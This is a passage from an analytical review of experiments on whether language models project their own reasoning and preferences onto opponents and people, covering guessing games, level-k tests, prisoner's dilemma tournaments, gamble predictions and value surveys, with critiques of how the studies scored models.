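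The students were wrong about the models they faced, ChatGPT (version 3.5) and Claude 2, which had both chosen 50. The mistake was harmless because any number below 50, including 0, beats two guesses of 50 in this game. GPT-3.5 Turbo also had a median guess of 50 in all three of Kim's conditions, so the students had credited an early model with the kind of play that became common only in later ones.

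Kim's second conclusion is that models rank themselves as the most rational players, above other AI and far above humans. This rests on a small gap between the results for other AI models and for "AI models like you", which appears in the averages of 20 of the 21 models. A simpler explanation is that a model expects players like itself to choose the same number as it does, which forces it to choose 0 whatever it assumes about who is more rational. This would also explain the last column of Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli's results, where Mistral Small 3.2 played at level 5 against experts but at equilibrium against itself. It would be less odd for a small model to reason from this symmetry than to rate itself more rational than an expert.

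Projection is more plausible when the opponent is another AI. In Kim's data, every model with a median guess of 0 against its own kind also had a median of 0 against other AI models, except GPT-4, whose median rose to 1. Claude Sonnet 4's median was 8 against its own kind and 9 against other AI models, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's was 50 against both. Each model seems to have expected other AI systems to play much as it did. Some of that is sound inference of the kind Dawes defended, because a language model belongs to the population it is judging.

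It was not an entirely accurate guide, though. If the 28 models had played one another under the "other AI models" prompt, their average guess would have been about 8.6 and the best guess about 5.8, by this report's calculation from the published means. The models that guessed 0 slightly overestimated the others' reasoning, and GPT-3.5 Turbo greatly underestimated it. Three old models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku, account for much of the difference. Without them, the best guess would have been about 3.7.

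## Experiments in which the opponent must be inferred from past play

An analyst is rarely told that an adversary is, say, an "expert", and has to infer how it thinks from its past actions. Models respond strongly to labels, but a label may only prompt them to recall how people usually describe such players, and reading a record takes a different skill. Few of the experiments can distinguish a model that projects its own reasoning onto the opponent from one that failed to spot the pattern in the opponent's past play.

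### Giving every level its own move

Binchi Zhang and Atrisha Sarkar made the most careful attempt in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*. They started from a flaw in some of the games that other researchers use. In these games, players at two different levels make the same move, so an observer cannot infer a player's level from that move.

Their example is a negotiation game, simplified from one Zhang and colleagues used in their work on GPT-4. Two players each claim part of a pool of items, and neither gets anything if the claims add up to more than the pool. Suppose the pool is five books and a level-0 player claims three. A level-1 player claims the other two. A level-2 player expects a claim of two and so claims three, as the level-0 player did. The claims keep alternating however far the players reason, so a claim of three could come from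 someone who hasn't thought about the opponent or from someone who has thought ten steps ahead.

Zhang and Sarkar therefore require a game to satisfy

a(j) ≠ a(k) for any two different levels j and k from 0 to K

where a(k) is the move of a level-k player. They call this level-K distinguishability.

Ring 11–20 is a new game designed to meet the condition. Five players sit in a ring, and each picks a number from 1 to 20 and receives that many points. A player earns 10 more for being exactly 3 below the left neighbour and 3 more for being exactly 7 above the right neighbour. A level-0 player picks 20. The best response to 20 is 17, then 14, then 11. Against neighbours who pick 11, picking 8 would earn 18 points and the safe choice of 20 would earn 20, but 18 earns 21, so the level-4 player picks 18. The full sequence is 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13, then 20 again. A model that just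 kept subtracting 3 would answer 8 at level 4 and be wrong from there on.

They also adapted three known games:

- In the modified 11–20 game, players request 50 to 70 and earn a bonus of 24 for being exactly 2 below the opponent, or 8 for being 1 below. The levels run 70, 68, 66 and so on down to 50.
- In the all-pay auction, players bid 0 to 10 and both pay their bids. The higher bidder wins 12, and a tie gives each player 6. Level 0 bids nothing and each further level bids one more.
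- In the Nash demand game, players demand 1 to 20. Both get their demands if these total 20 or less. Otherwise the lower demand gets 80% of what it asked for and the higher gets nothing. The levels run 20, 19, 18 and so on to 11, then 9.

A model could get most of these three sequences right by extending the first step, so Ring 11–20 is better evidence that a model carries out each step.

### Told the level, or shown thirty moves

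Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 (27B), Gemma 4 (31B) and DeepSeek V4 Pro against opponents at levels 0 to 9, so the correct answer ranged from level 1 to level 10. In one condition, the prompt stated how deeply the opponent reasoned. In the other, the prompt did not describe the opponent, but the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past choices.

Those choices contained some noise. An opponent at level 1 or above picked each move with a probability proportional to

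exp(λ × scaled payoff)

where the scaled payoff runs from 0 for the worst move to 1 for the best, given what the opponent believes. A higher λ (lambda) makes the opponent more consistent. The table lists the percentage of correct answers, with λ at 10, the most consistent setting, for the records.

| Model | 11–20: told | 11–20: shown | Auction: told | Auction: shown | Demand: told | Demand: shown | Ring: told | Ring: shown |
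|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49 | 81 | 54 | 14 | 49 | 2 | 41 | 61 |
| Qwen 3.6 (27B) | 91 | 91 | 93 | 10 | 84 | 1 | 86 | 64 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 89 | 90 | 88 | 14 | 88 | 3 | 71 | 66 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90 | 81 | 91 | 18 | 87 | 1 | 87 | 55 |

When told the opponent's level, three of the four models mostly answered correctly up to depth 10, although Gemma became less accurate at depths 9 and 10. These models can therefore reason through far more steps than the one or two that people usually take in guessing games.

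Sonnet's low scores are less serious than they look, since at least 91% of its answers in every game were within one level of the target. Beyond depth 4, it worked out each best response correctly but tended to stop one step short, as if the opponent were slightly shallower than the prompt described. Projection is unlikely to cause that error in a model that can reason more deeply than its opponent. The prompt also switched at that point from describing the opponent in sentences to giving its level as a number, and Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of depth.

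When the models were shown the opponent's past play instead, they kept their accuracy in the 11–20 game, lost some of it in the ring game, and lost almost all of it in the other two games. They seem able to reason ten steps ahead, but often can't tell from an opponent's behaviour how many steps to use.

### What counted as a correct reply

I think that reading is too harsh, because the experiment counted an answer as correct only if it was the best reply to the opponent's single most likely move. The opponents also made other moves, and a player who wants points should allow for those.

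We can calculate how much this matters from the published payoffs and noise formula. In the auction, a level-5 opponent bids 5 about 63% of the time, 6 about 23% and 7 about 9%. The bid scored as correct, 6, earns 3.0 points on average, while a bid of 7 earns 3.9. The best bid is one above the scored answer for every opponent from level 1 to level 8. Between 78% and 90% of the models' bids were within one level of the target, so many of the bids marked wrong may have been better than the ones marked correct.

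The gap is wider in the Nash demand game. A level-1 opponent demands 19 only 41% of the time and often demands rather less. The answer scored as correct, 18, earns 5.9 points on average, while 15 earns 10.5. A model that chose 15 for its higher payoff would miss the target by three levels.

In the 11–20 game, opponents make their most likely choice between 76% and 96% of the time, and the answer scored as correct is the best one at every depth except the first and last. Each depth supplies a tenth of the trials, so a model that was right at the other eight depths would score at least 80%, and all four models scored at least that. The differences between games therefore reflect how noisy the records were and are weak evidence of how well the models read their opponents.

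The same problem affects the result that looks most like projection. When the record of past play came from a level-0 opponent, the models identified it correctly in their written reasoning, but their choices corresponded to reasoning several steps too far. This looks like projection because the models seem unable to set aside their own way of reasoning, even when they know the opponent isn't thinking.

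But the level-0 opponent in this condition picked numbers at random, instead of always bidding 0 or requesting the maximum as it did in the other condition. The next table compares the scored answer with the reply that earns most against random play.

| Game | Scored as correct (average points) | Best reply (average points) | Level recorded for the best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 68 (69.5) | 70 (70.0) | 0 |
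| All-pay auction | 1 (0.6) | 10 (1.5) | 10 |
| Nash demand | 19 (1.7) | 10 (9.0) | None |
| Ring 11–20 | 17 (17.7) | 20 (20.2) | Ambiguous |

In the auction, a model that saw random bids and sensibly bid 10 would be scored as reasoning ten steps. In the demand game, a demand of 11 earns almost as much as the best reply but counts as level 9. Zhang and Sarkar warn against comparing accuracy at this depth between the two conditions, but they still describe the models as reasoning too many steps. The models may have done so in some trials, but checking this would require the raw choices, which are in the released logs, rather than the averages.

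Something similar happened at the other end of the scale, against a level-9 opponent in the 11–20 game. The models identified this opponent almost exactly, but in 64 of 80 trials they requested 70 rather than the scored answer of 50. Requesting 70 was better, because the opponent makes its usual choice of 52 only 76% of the time. A request of 50 therefore earns 68.3 on average, while a request of 70 always earns at least 70. So these requests don't show that the models failed to act on their belief about the opponent.

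Using data from all three noise levels, Zhang and Sarkar also checked whether a model did better when it wrote that the opponent was reasoning about the model's own choice, as in "the opponent expects me to choose 14".

| Model | Trials with such a statement | Accuracy with it | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 40% | 19% |
| Qwen 3.6 (27B) | 28% | 30% | 12% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 39% | 21% | 16% |
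| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 66% | 21% | 10% |

Every model was more accurate when it made the statement, and three were roughly twice as accurate. This is only a correlation, since the experiment didn't control when models made the statement, and they may have made it more often in easier games. A model that thinks this way also tends to settle on one predicted move, which the scoring rewards. Sonnet was the most accurate overall but made the statement least often, so the figures don't support the researchers' further suggestion that better models make it more often.

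The prompt didn't justify the statement either, because the 30 choices came from the opponent's games against other players. The researchers label the statement "spurious recursion" in their code. A model that wrote it was assuming by default that the opponent thought strategically. This was true of every opponent except the random one, out of ten, so the experiment rewarded an assumption that could be projection.

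### Opponents that follow a simple rule

Repeated games against simple programs avoid most of these scoring problems, because the points show who read the opponent better. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, had six models play rock–paper–scissors against two bots, in three runs of 50 rounds each. They compared the results with those of people who played the same bots in an earlier study.

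Each bot followed its own rule 80% of the time after a win or a loss and chose at random after a tie. The first bot's rule was to repeat a winning move and, after a loss, switch to the move that beats its last one (from rock to paper, for example). The second bot's rule was to repeat a losing move and, after a win, switch to the move that loses to its last one (from rock to scissors). The table gives each player's wins minus the bot's.

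| Player | First bot | Second bot |
|---|---|---|
| People | +2.0 | +6.4 |
| Average of the six models | +4.5 | −6.4 |
| GPT-4o | +12.3 | −6.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −3.7 | −5.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| o1 | +5.3 | −6.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +7.0 | −20.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | +6.0 | +0.7 |

People beat both bots, while the models beat one and lost to the other. One habit could explain much of this. After a loss, many of the models usually switched to the move that loses to their last one. For example, a model that plays scissors and loses to rock switches to paper. The first bot plays rock again, so the model wins. The second bot switches to scissors and beats the model again. The models hardly changed this habit from one bot to the other. People adapted, and against the second bot they repeated their winning moves over 20 percentage points more often.

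Each pairing played three matches, so the individual scores are rough, and DeepSeek-R1 alone accounts for about half of the total deficit against the second bot. The reasoning models had no clear advantage. These results fit the prediction that a model that projects will adjust too little to evidence, but a model can also adjust too little without projecting. The habit amounts to expecting opponents to repeat what has just worked, which the models themselves often didn't do.

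Zheng and colleagues found the same rigidity in the prisoner's dilemma. When the chance of another round rose from 50% to 75%, people's cooperation rose from 27% to 38%, while the models' average stayed at 38%. That average includes models that almost always made the same choice, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cooperated in at least 98% of these rounds, and DeepSeek-R1, which cooperated in fewer than 2%.

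### Mistaking retaliation for hostility

The strategy of an opponent that reacts to a player's moves is harder to infer than that of one that doesn't, because the opponent's past moves partly reflect the player's own behaviour. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) studied this in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, using a small reasoning model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. It played 250 prisoner's dilemma games of 30 rounds each against five programs. One always cooperated, one always defected and one chose at random. "Tit-for-tat" started by cooperating and then copied the model's last move, and "grim" cooperated until the model first defected and then always defected. The prompt didn't name the game or the opponent, and it showed only the last ten rounds.

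The researchers tracked the model's belief by cutting off its written reasoning after each sentence and asking it a multiple-choice question about which of the five programs it was facing. They asked about its next move in the same way.

| Opponent | Correctly identified before reasoning | After reasoning | Probability of the best move before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
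| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

Reasoning improved the model's play against four of the opponents but worsened it against tit-for-tat. The best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate, but the model increasingly mistook it for the program that always defects, and the model's defection rate rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 73%.

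Part of this was unavoidable, because once both sides have defected for ten rounds, tit-for-tat and constant defection leave identical records. But the model's own defections helped create that record, and it could have tested its belief at the risk of only a few points. With these payoffs and a 70% chance of another round, continued mutual defection is worth about 3.3 points in total, while switching permanently to cooperation is worth 7 against tit-for-tat. Cooperating twice in a row as a test would raise the expected score of any player who thought tit-for-tat more than about 32% likely.

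This is almost the reverse of mirror-imaging. A model that defected in response to defection and assumed its opponent did the same would have recognised tit-for-tat. This model instead inferred that its opponent was unconditionally hostile.

In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended with the wrong identification, the model had made the right one earlier in its reasoning. This figure is less striking than it sounds, because the model's answer could change sharply from one sentence to the next and it had many chances to land on the right program. The clearer result is that the model expressed confusion less often as a game went on, whether or not its belief was correct.

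### Tournaments and public goods

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) put models against a wider mix of opponents in seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments. Most tournaments began with 24 players, two copies each of ten classic programs and of two language models. After each of the first four phases, strategies that had scored well gained copies and weak ones lost them. Before every move, the model saw the payoffs, the chance that the match would end and the moves so far, and wrote a short rationale.

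One of the classic programs, a useful baseline for the models, starts with four possible opponents (tit-for-tat, grim, constant cooperation and constant defection). It updates the probability of each after every move by Bayes's rule and plays the best response to the most likely one. In the tournament with GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash where play had a 10% chance of ending after each round, both models survived easily, but the program grew more, from two copies to seven. GPT-4o mini grew to three and Gemini stayed at two.

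The models differed most sharply when the chance of the game ending was 75%. Gemini cooperated in 2% of its moves and took over most of the population, while GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96% and died out. This contrast had little to do with inferring opponents' strategies, since Gemini had adapted to the rules of the game.

The players in the last tournament were three language models, the Bayesian program and a random one. The language models cooperated more than in most of the other tournaments, and Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that Gemini realised it wasn't facing simple automatons. Gemini could infer this only from the moves in its prompt, most of which were cooperative. It could have been responding to cooperation with cooperation, without inferring what its opponents were. The researchers ran each setting only once, and the models they used were small even by 2025 standards.

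Teo tested whether models revise their play over time in a public goods game. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 to each player, so the group gains from contributing but each individual does better by keeping everything. In the human data, from 96 people in St. Gallen, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. Averaged over the settings Teo tried, contributions from the Qwen 2.5 models rose at all six sizes, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round. The models also did not cut their contributions when the prompt announced the final round.

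Teo concludes that a model retrieves one level of reasoning for a type of game and keeps it, without updating its beliefs about the other players. The evidence that models don't update is thin, because every group consisted of copies of the same model. If the others contribute steadily, a player has no reason to change its expectations. Groups of people, by contrast, usually include some who keep their tokens, and the rest react to them.

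A separate test supports this objection. Teo told models what the other three would contribute and asked how much they would contribute in response. The largest, a 32-billion-parameter model, gave between 0.47 and 0.70 tokens more for each extra token from the others, close to the human range of 0.5 to 0.7. The 1.5-billion model gave only 0.12 to 0.23 more. So the largest model does respond to others when their behaviour varies. A better test of updating would have put it in a group with people, or with programs whose contributions fell. The study covers one family of models, and Teo mentions another benchmark in which larger models did defect in the final round.

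### How well beliefs follow the evidence

Bayes's rule sets a standard for how far each move should shift a belief. Suppose an opponent is one of two types, and the first plays A 80% of the time while the second plays it 40% of the time. Each A should double the odds in favour of the first type. In general, the change in the logarithm of the odds should equal

ln [ P(move | type 1) / P(move | type 2) ]

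Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, compared the belief updates of three open-weight models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) with this standard. They measured beliefs by asking the models directly and by training a probe, a simple statistical tool, to predict the truth about the opponent from the numbers inside the model just before it chose a move.

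The beliefs that the probes recovered changed by about the right amount early in a game but too little later. In simple matrix games, the correlation with the correct updates fell to less than half its starting value by round 10. In a three-player version of Kuhn poker, a simplified card game in which each player holds one hidden card, it fell that far by the third turn. The probes also recovered the opponent's first and latest moves from Llama more easily than those in the middle. If an adversary changed its behavior mid-game, the change might affect the model's beliefs less than it should.

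Another of their experiments is relevant to preference projection. The models had to decide which of two types of opponent they faced. In one of the three versions of the task, the types differed only in how often they played each move, and the larger models were right more than 75% of the time. In another, the types differed in their payoffs, so the models had to infer the opponent's goals from its moves. Accuracy there was below 65% and sometimes close to chance. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, which probably hurt them most in this harder version. Even so, inferring goals from behaviour was much harder for them than counting moves.

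*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) assumes, more optimistically, that language models behave roughly like Bayesian learners when they see a history of play. The argument holds only if a model gives at least some probability to whatever the opponent actually does. It also relies on evidence from settings that don't change over time, whereas the drift that Sobotka and colleagues found appeared as interactions grew longer. *SAGE* (2026) describes a game-playing agent that gives its language model two running estimates of the opponent's type, one from the whole history and one from recent play, instead of relying on the model to keep track.

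### Whether written reasoning reveals what a model believes

Much of the evidence about what models think of their opponents comes from the rationales they write before they move. Payne and Alloui-Cros trust this evidence most, arguing that a model reaches its decision by writing the rationale. They collected almost 32,000 rationales and had two language models classify a tenth of them. About three quarters of those contained some modelling of the opponent.

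The paper's best evidence that the models' written reasoning affects their moves is an error by Gemini. In the tournament with a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini once calculated that a match would last four rounds on average, when the true figure is 1.33, and then cooperated on the grounds that the match would be long. It almost never cooperated otherwise in that tournament, so this move is hard to explain if the written reasoning had no effect on it. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a model already inclined to cooperate might also produce a faulty justification.

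The correlations are weaker support. After a defection, OpenAI's models retaliated 76% of the time when their rationales discussed the opponent and never when they didn't, but a model that is about to retaliate will naturally mention the defection. The count of three quarters is also uncertain, because the two classifiers disagreed in 424 cases. One counted only explicit hypotheses, such as "they seem to be playing tit-for-tat", while the other counted any reference to the opponent's past moves. Only the stricter standard comes close to measuring attributed depth.

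Zhang and Sarkar found that when the prompt gave the opponent's level, the level implied by a model's text nearly always matched the level implied by its choice. They treat this agreement as an upper estimate because they could compare the two only where both were clear, and cases with confused reasoning were more likely to be excluded.

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube tested the connection more directly by deleting single sentences from the model's reasoning. Some deletions changed the model's predictions for later sentences, so at least part of the text influenced what followed. Changes in the model's belief about its opponent also tended to come before changes in its intended move. But when they decoded the model's internal activity, they found concepts that the text left out or mentioned only later. In one game against tit-for-tat, words related to exploitation appeared internally 605 tokens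 (word fragments) before the model wrote any of them.

A model's answers can also be less accurate than the information it holds. In four of five tests, Sobotka and colleagues' probes were more accurate about the hidden facts of a game than the model's own answers. A model's choices are no more reliable as a guide to its beliefs. In the matrix games, a best response to the belief the probe recovered would have earned more than the model's actual play about 95% of the time, and the same pattern held for the beliefs the models stated. These models had to answer with a single letter, and models that can reason at length may use their beliefs better.

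## Tests of whether models predict people's choices and values from their own

Most of the games described so far left little room for players to differ in what they wanted. Outside such games, people differ in things like how much they dislike risk or how much religion matters to them. A test for preference projection needs the model's own answer to a question, its estimate of how other people answer, and those people's actual answers. Most studies lack at least one of these.

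### Choices between gambles

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) used 9,831 problems from choices13k, a collection of about 13,000 problems in which people chose between two gambles. They asked models from 2024 which gamble a person would choose, what percentage of people would choose each gamble, and which gamble the model itself would choose.

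The researchers compared the answers with expected value, the average payoff of a gamble weighted by probability. The table gives correlations for models that reasoned step by step.

| Model | Predictions and people's real choices | Predictions and higher expected value | Model's own choices and higher expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
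| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 | Not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with expected value. The models therefore greatly overestimated how rational people are, and predicted choices about as rational as their own. The larger Llama model also predicted more rational choices than the smaller one did for the same people. We would expect both results if models project their own reasoning onto people.

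The wording of the prompts offers another explanation, though. The person was described as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", and the prompt for the model's own choice contained the same phrase. A model that took this literally would calculate expected value both times without projecting its own reasoning onto the person.

Expected value was also an imperfect standard of rationality, so some choices that looked irrational may have been sensible. According to the prompt, the person would receive 10% of the reward as a bonus, and a loss would count as zero. Under that rule, a gamble with equal chances of winning $20 and losing $50 has an expected value of −$15 but pays an average bonus of $1, twice the bonus from a certain $5.

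A single answer also doesn't show how confident a model is. A forecaster who thinks 60% of people will pick gamble A gives the same answer, "A", as one who thinks everybody will. Asking for percentages avoids this problem. GPT-4o's percentages still correlated at 0.85 with expected value, so the overestimate was real. But their mean squared error against people's choices was 0.13, compared with 0.16 for its single answers.

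The results also depended heavily on step-by-step reasoning. When GPT-4 Turbo had to answer without it, its predictions correlated with expected value at only 0.41, and it seemed to ignore the probabilities in some problems. An appendix table gives GPT-4o's correlation with expected value as 0.54, while the main results give 0.94 for what appears to be the same test, so one of the figures may be mislabelled.

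Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys. These predictions were less rational than its predictions for people, and closer to people's actual choices. GPT-4o could evidently represent a less rational chooser, but it predicted that people would choose more rationally than they did.

In a second experiment, the models inferred people's preferences from their choices. They compared pairs of decisions and judged which one was stronger evidence that somebody liked a particular sweet. Choosing it over two other sweets, for example, is stronger evidence than choosing it over one. The benchmark used Bayes's rule to estimate what a person values from an observed choice, assuming that people, like Zhang and Sarkar's simulated opponents, usually pick the better option but sometimes a worse one. GPT-4o's rankings correlated at 0.95 with this benchmark and 0.97 with people's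 rankings. When the items were electric shocks instead of sweets, the correlations were 0.74 and 0.87.

People interpret one another as more rational than they really are, and the models did too. Liu and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people expected others to be closer to risk-neutral than they were themselves. A model could have learned this assumption from human writing, and its error about gambles would then be a learned belief rather than projection. However, the benchmark allows for mistakes, so agreeing with it doesn't require believing that people are perfectly rational.

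### Newer models and models trained on human choices

The newer evidence covers only parts of this comparison. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports the models' own choices between a gamble and a certain amount. In its main condition, GPT-5.2 took the gamble 99% of the time when the gamble had the higher expected value and 3% when it had the lower one. The figures were 84% and 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 83% and 54% for the older GPT-4o mini. When the two options had equal expected value, GPT-5.2 gambled 28% of the time, so it somewhat preferred the certain amount. These results don't show what the models expect people to choose.

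Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave several families of models a large set of experiments designed to reveal human biases. Larger or more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but in tasks about beliefs the large, advanced models were often rational. If the trend in preferences holds generally, a newer model that projects its preferences onto people would make smaller errors about them than an older one, because its preferences would be closer to theirs.

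Models' predictions of particular people are still too rational. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins", language models each given a real person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then ran 19 new studies on the people and their twins and compared the answers on 164 outcomes.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
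|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All the earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

*Accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a share of the answer scale.*

Even with all those answers, the twins were barely more accurate than the same model with no information about the person. The model may have substituted its own view for the person's, or it may have stayed close to a general guess, as a good forecaster with weak evidence should. Peng and colleagues list excessive rationality among five distortions in the twins' answers, along with stereotyping and ideological bias. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) found that twins behaved more like *Homo economicus*, the calculating agent of economic theory, than like human decision-makers.

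Training on human choices can correct much of a model's tendency to overestimate human rationality. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on a large collection of psychology experiments. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) reports that the collection covered more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants in 160 tasks, and that the model predicted behaviour better than the best specialised model for every task. It also argues that Centaur models behaviour without explaining the thinking behind it, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical doubts too. These doubts matter less if the goal is only to predict choices. Centaur's success suggests that ordinary models overestimate human rationality by default, not because they are unable to represent how people choose.

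### Whether models expect others to agree with them

The false consensus effect, in which people overestimate how many others share their choices, is the closest human parallel to preference projection. *People will agree what I think* (Choi, Hong and Kim, 2024) tested four models for it with stories from Ross, Greene and House's original study. In one story, a driver whose speeding ticket contains errors must either pay the fine or contest the ticket. Each model played 40 student characters. The prompt included the character's choice, and the model then estimated how many people would agree.

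The table shows how many percentage points higher the model's estimate for the first option was when its character had chosen that option rather than the other.

| Story | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 2 | Mixtral | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term paper | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 | 21.5 |
| Supermarket | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 | 18.3 |
| Traffic ticket | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 20.1 |
| Space programme | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 | 17.2 |

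Choi and colleagues conclude that popular models show the effect, though generally less than people do. But the experiment can't establish that the consensus is false. As in the sandwich-board study, sound inference from a single choice can produce a gap of up to 33 points, and only one figure in the table is larger. The experiment also didn't compare the models' estimates with people's actual choices.

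The researchers also assigned the models' choices, because models left to choose for themselves nearly always picked the same option. Their paper reports those free choices, which allows a rough check. Leaving out one case in which Claude's free choices were evenly split, there are 15 combinations of model and story. The model expected most people to make its usual choice in 12 of the 15 when the prompt assigned that choice, but in only six when the prompt assigned the opposite one. The estimates seem to have followed the choice in the prompt more than the model's own inclination.

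In the traffic story, the clearest example, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral always contested the ticket when free to choose. But even when their character had contested it, they predicted that between 57% and 70% of people would pay the fine, if the published figures follow the paper's definition.

Arguments in the prompt also had large effects. When the prompt included reasons against the character's choice, Claude's gap in the supermarket story fell from 25.5 points to −29.5. The gap usually shrank when models wrote out some reasoning first, but asking GPT-4 to reconsider its reasoning raised its gap in the same story from 8.3 to 24.5.

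A better test would have a model answer many survey questions with known results, estimate how many people gave each answer, and then fit

estimate = a + b × true share + c × model's own answer

where the own answer is 1 if the model agrees with the statement and 0 if it doesn't. If c is above zero, the model's opinion predicts its estimate even after the true share is taken into account. A positive c could still come from training text that shaped both the opinion and the estimate, but without this control a correct estimate can look like projection whenever the model happens to hold the majority view. Nobody appears to have published such a test on language models.

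*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) found that many models put Kamala Harris's favourability at 60–80% or more during the 2024 US presidential campaign, while polls showed a nearly even split. The errors for Donald Trump were smaller, with estimates too high compared with some polls and too low compared with others. The paper warns that the models may have been reproducing skewed training data. Because it did not measure the models' own preferences, it cannot show whether left-leaning models were projecting.

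Some errors that resemble projection may come from a bias towards socially desirable answers. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) compared simulated survey respondents with real ones and found that GPT-4.1 mini favoured the socially desirable option on most questions. Other models make the opposite error from false consensus, predicting disagreement where people would agree. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) found that versions of GPT-3.5 predicted different opinions for men and women on obviously true or false statements, such as "A circle is round".

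### Default values and persona prompts

If models project their own values onto other countries, the result should lean Western. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that five GPT models' answers, when compared with national surveys, were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. In the later models, adding a national identity to the prompt improved the match for 71–81% of countries but didn't remove the skew. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), models told to answer as a "typical person" gave answers that placed them among Catholic European countries. The simulated answers also varied much less than those of real people.

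Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared several ways of mentioning a country in a prompt. They gave four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, and treated each model's answer to the plain question in English as its own opinion. They then told the model that the user was from a certain country, asked it to answer as a person from that country, or asked it to predict how such a person would answer. The 13 groups of respondents came from countries including Egypt, India, Russia and China.

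Dividing each improvement by the original distance between the model's opinion and the survey gives the share of the gap that each prompt closed.

| Model | User's country stated | Answer as a person from there | Predict that person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 16% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | −2% | 6% | 11% |

These shares understate how well the models did, because each model's single answer to a question was compared with the responses of a whole population. If a country splits evenly between yes and no, either answer is half the scale away from the country's responses, so no model could have matched them exactly.

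Even so, the models' predictions don't seem to simply repeat their own values. GPT-5.4's predictions differed from its own answers by 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, but were only 0.07 closer to the survey. It predicted different values for people in other countries, but often the wrong ones. Claude's predictions differed from its own answers by 0.21 and were only 0.02 closer to the survey. The models improved most on religion, gender roles and work, where differences between countries are well known, and had more trouble with democracy and trust in institutions. Stereotypes might explain this pattern.

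For GPT-5.4 and Gemini, asking for a prediction worked better than role-play in all 13 groups. In role-play, a model may mix its own way of answering with its idea of the other person. Using the respondents' language without naming a country did little to improve the match, and made it slightly worse for three of the four models. Similarly, *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) found that simulated lottery choices were further from the real ones when the models worked in Chinese than in English, even though Chinese was closer to the respondents' everyday language.

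Personas may work better when they spell out a person's values. In *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026), models given explicit values reproduced the human pattern of which values tend to go together. But in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), models given value profiles based on survey data often failed from the start to express those values in discussions. One difference is that the first experiment used a questionnaire, while the second had another language model judge values from conversation, which is more subjective. Models may also be better at answering a questionnaire in line with assigned values than at arguing consistently from them.

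### Inferring an opponent's preferences from its offers

Preference projection matters most when the other side wants something different. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reports that, by default, models split money more fairly than people and cooperate more in prisoner's dilemmas. A model that projected these preferences would therefore expect its opponents to be generous. In a negotiation, it could check that expectation against their offers.

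Kuru, Doğru and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models Through Opponent Modeling*, had eight models infer preferences from offers alone. The negotiators were computer programs bargaining over several issues at once, such as the destination and accommodation for a holiday. Each program valued an offer o as

U(o) = Σ W(i) × V(i, o)

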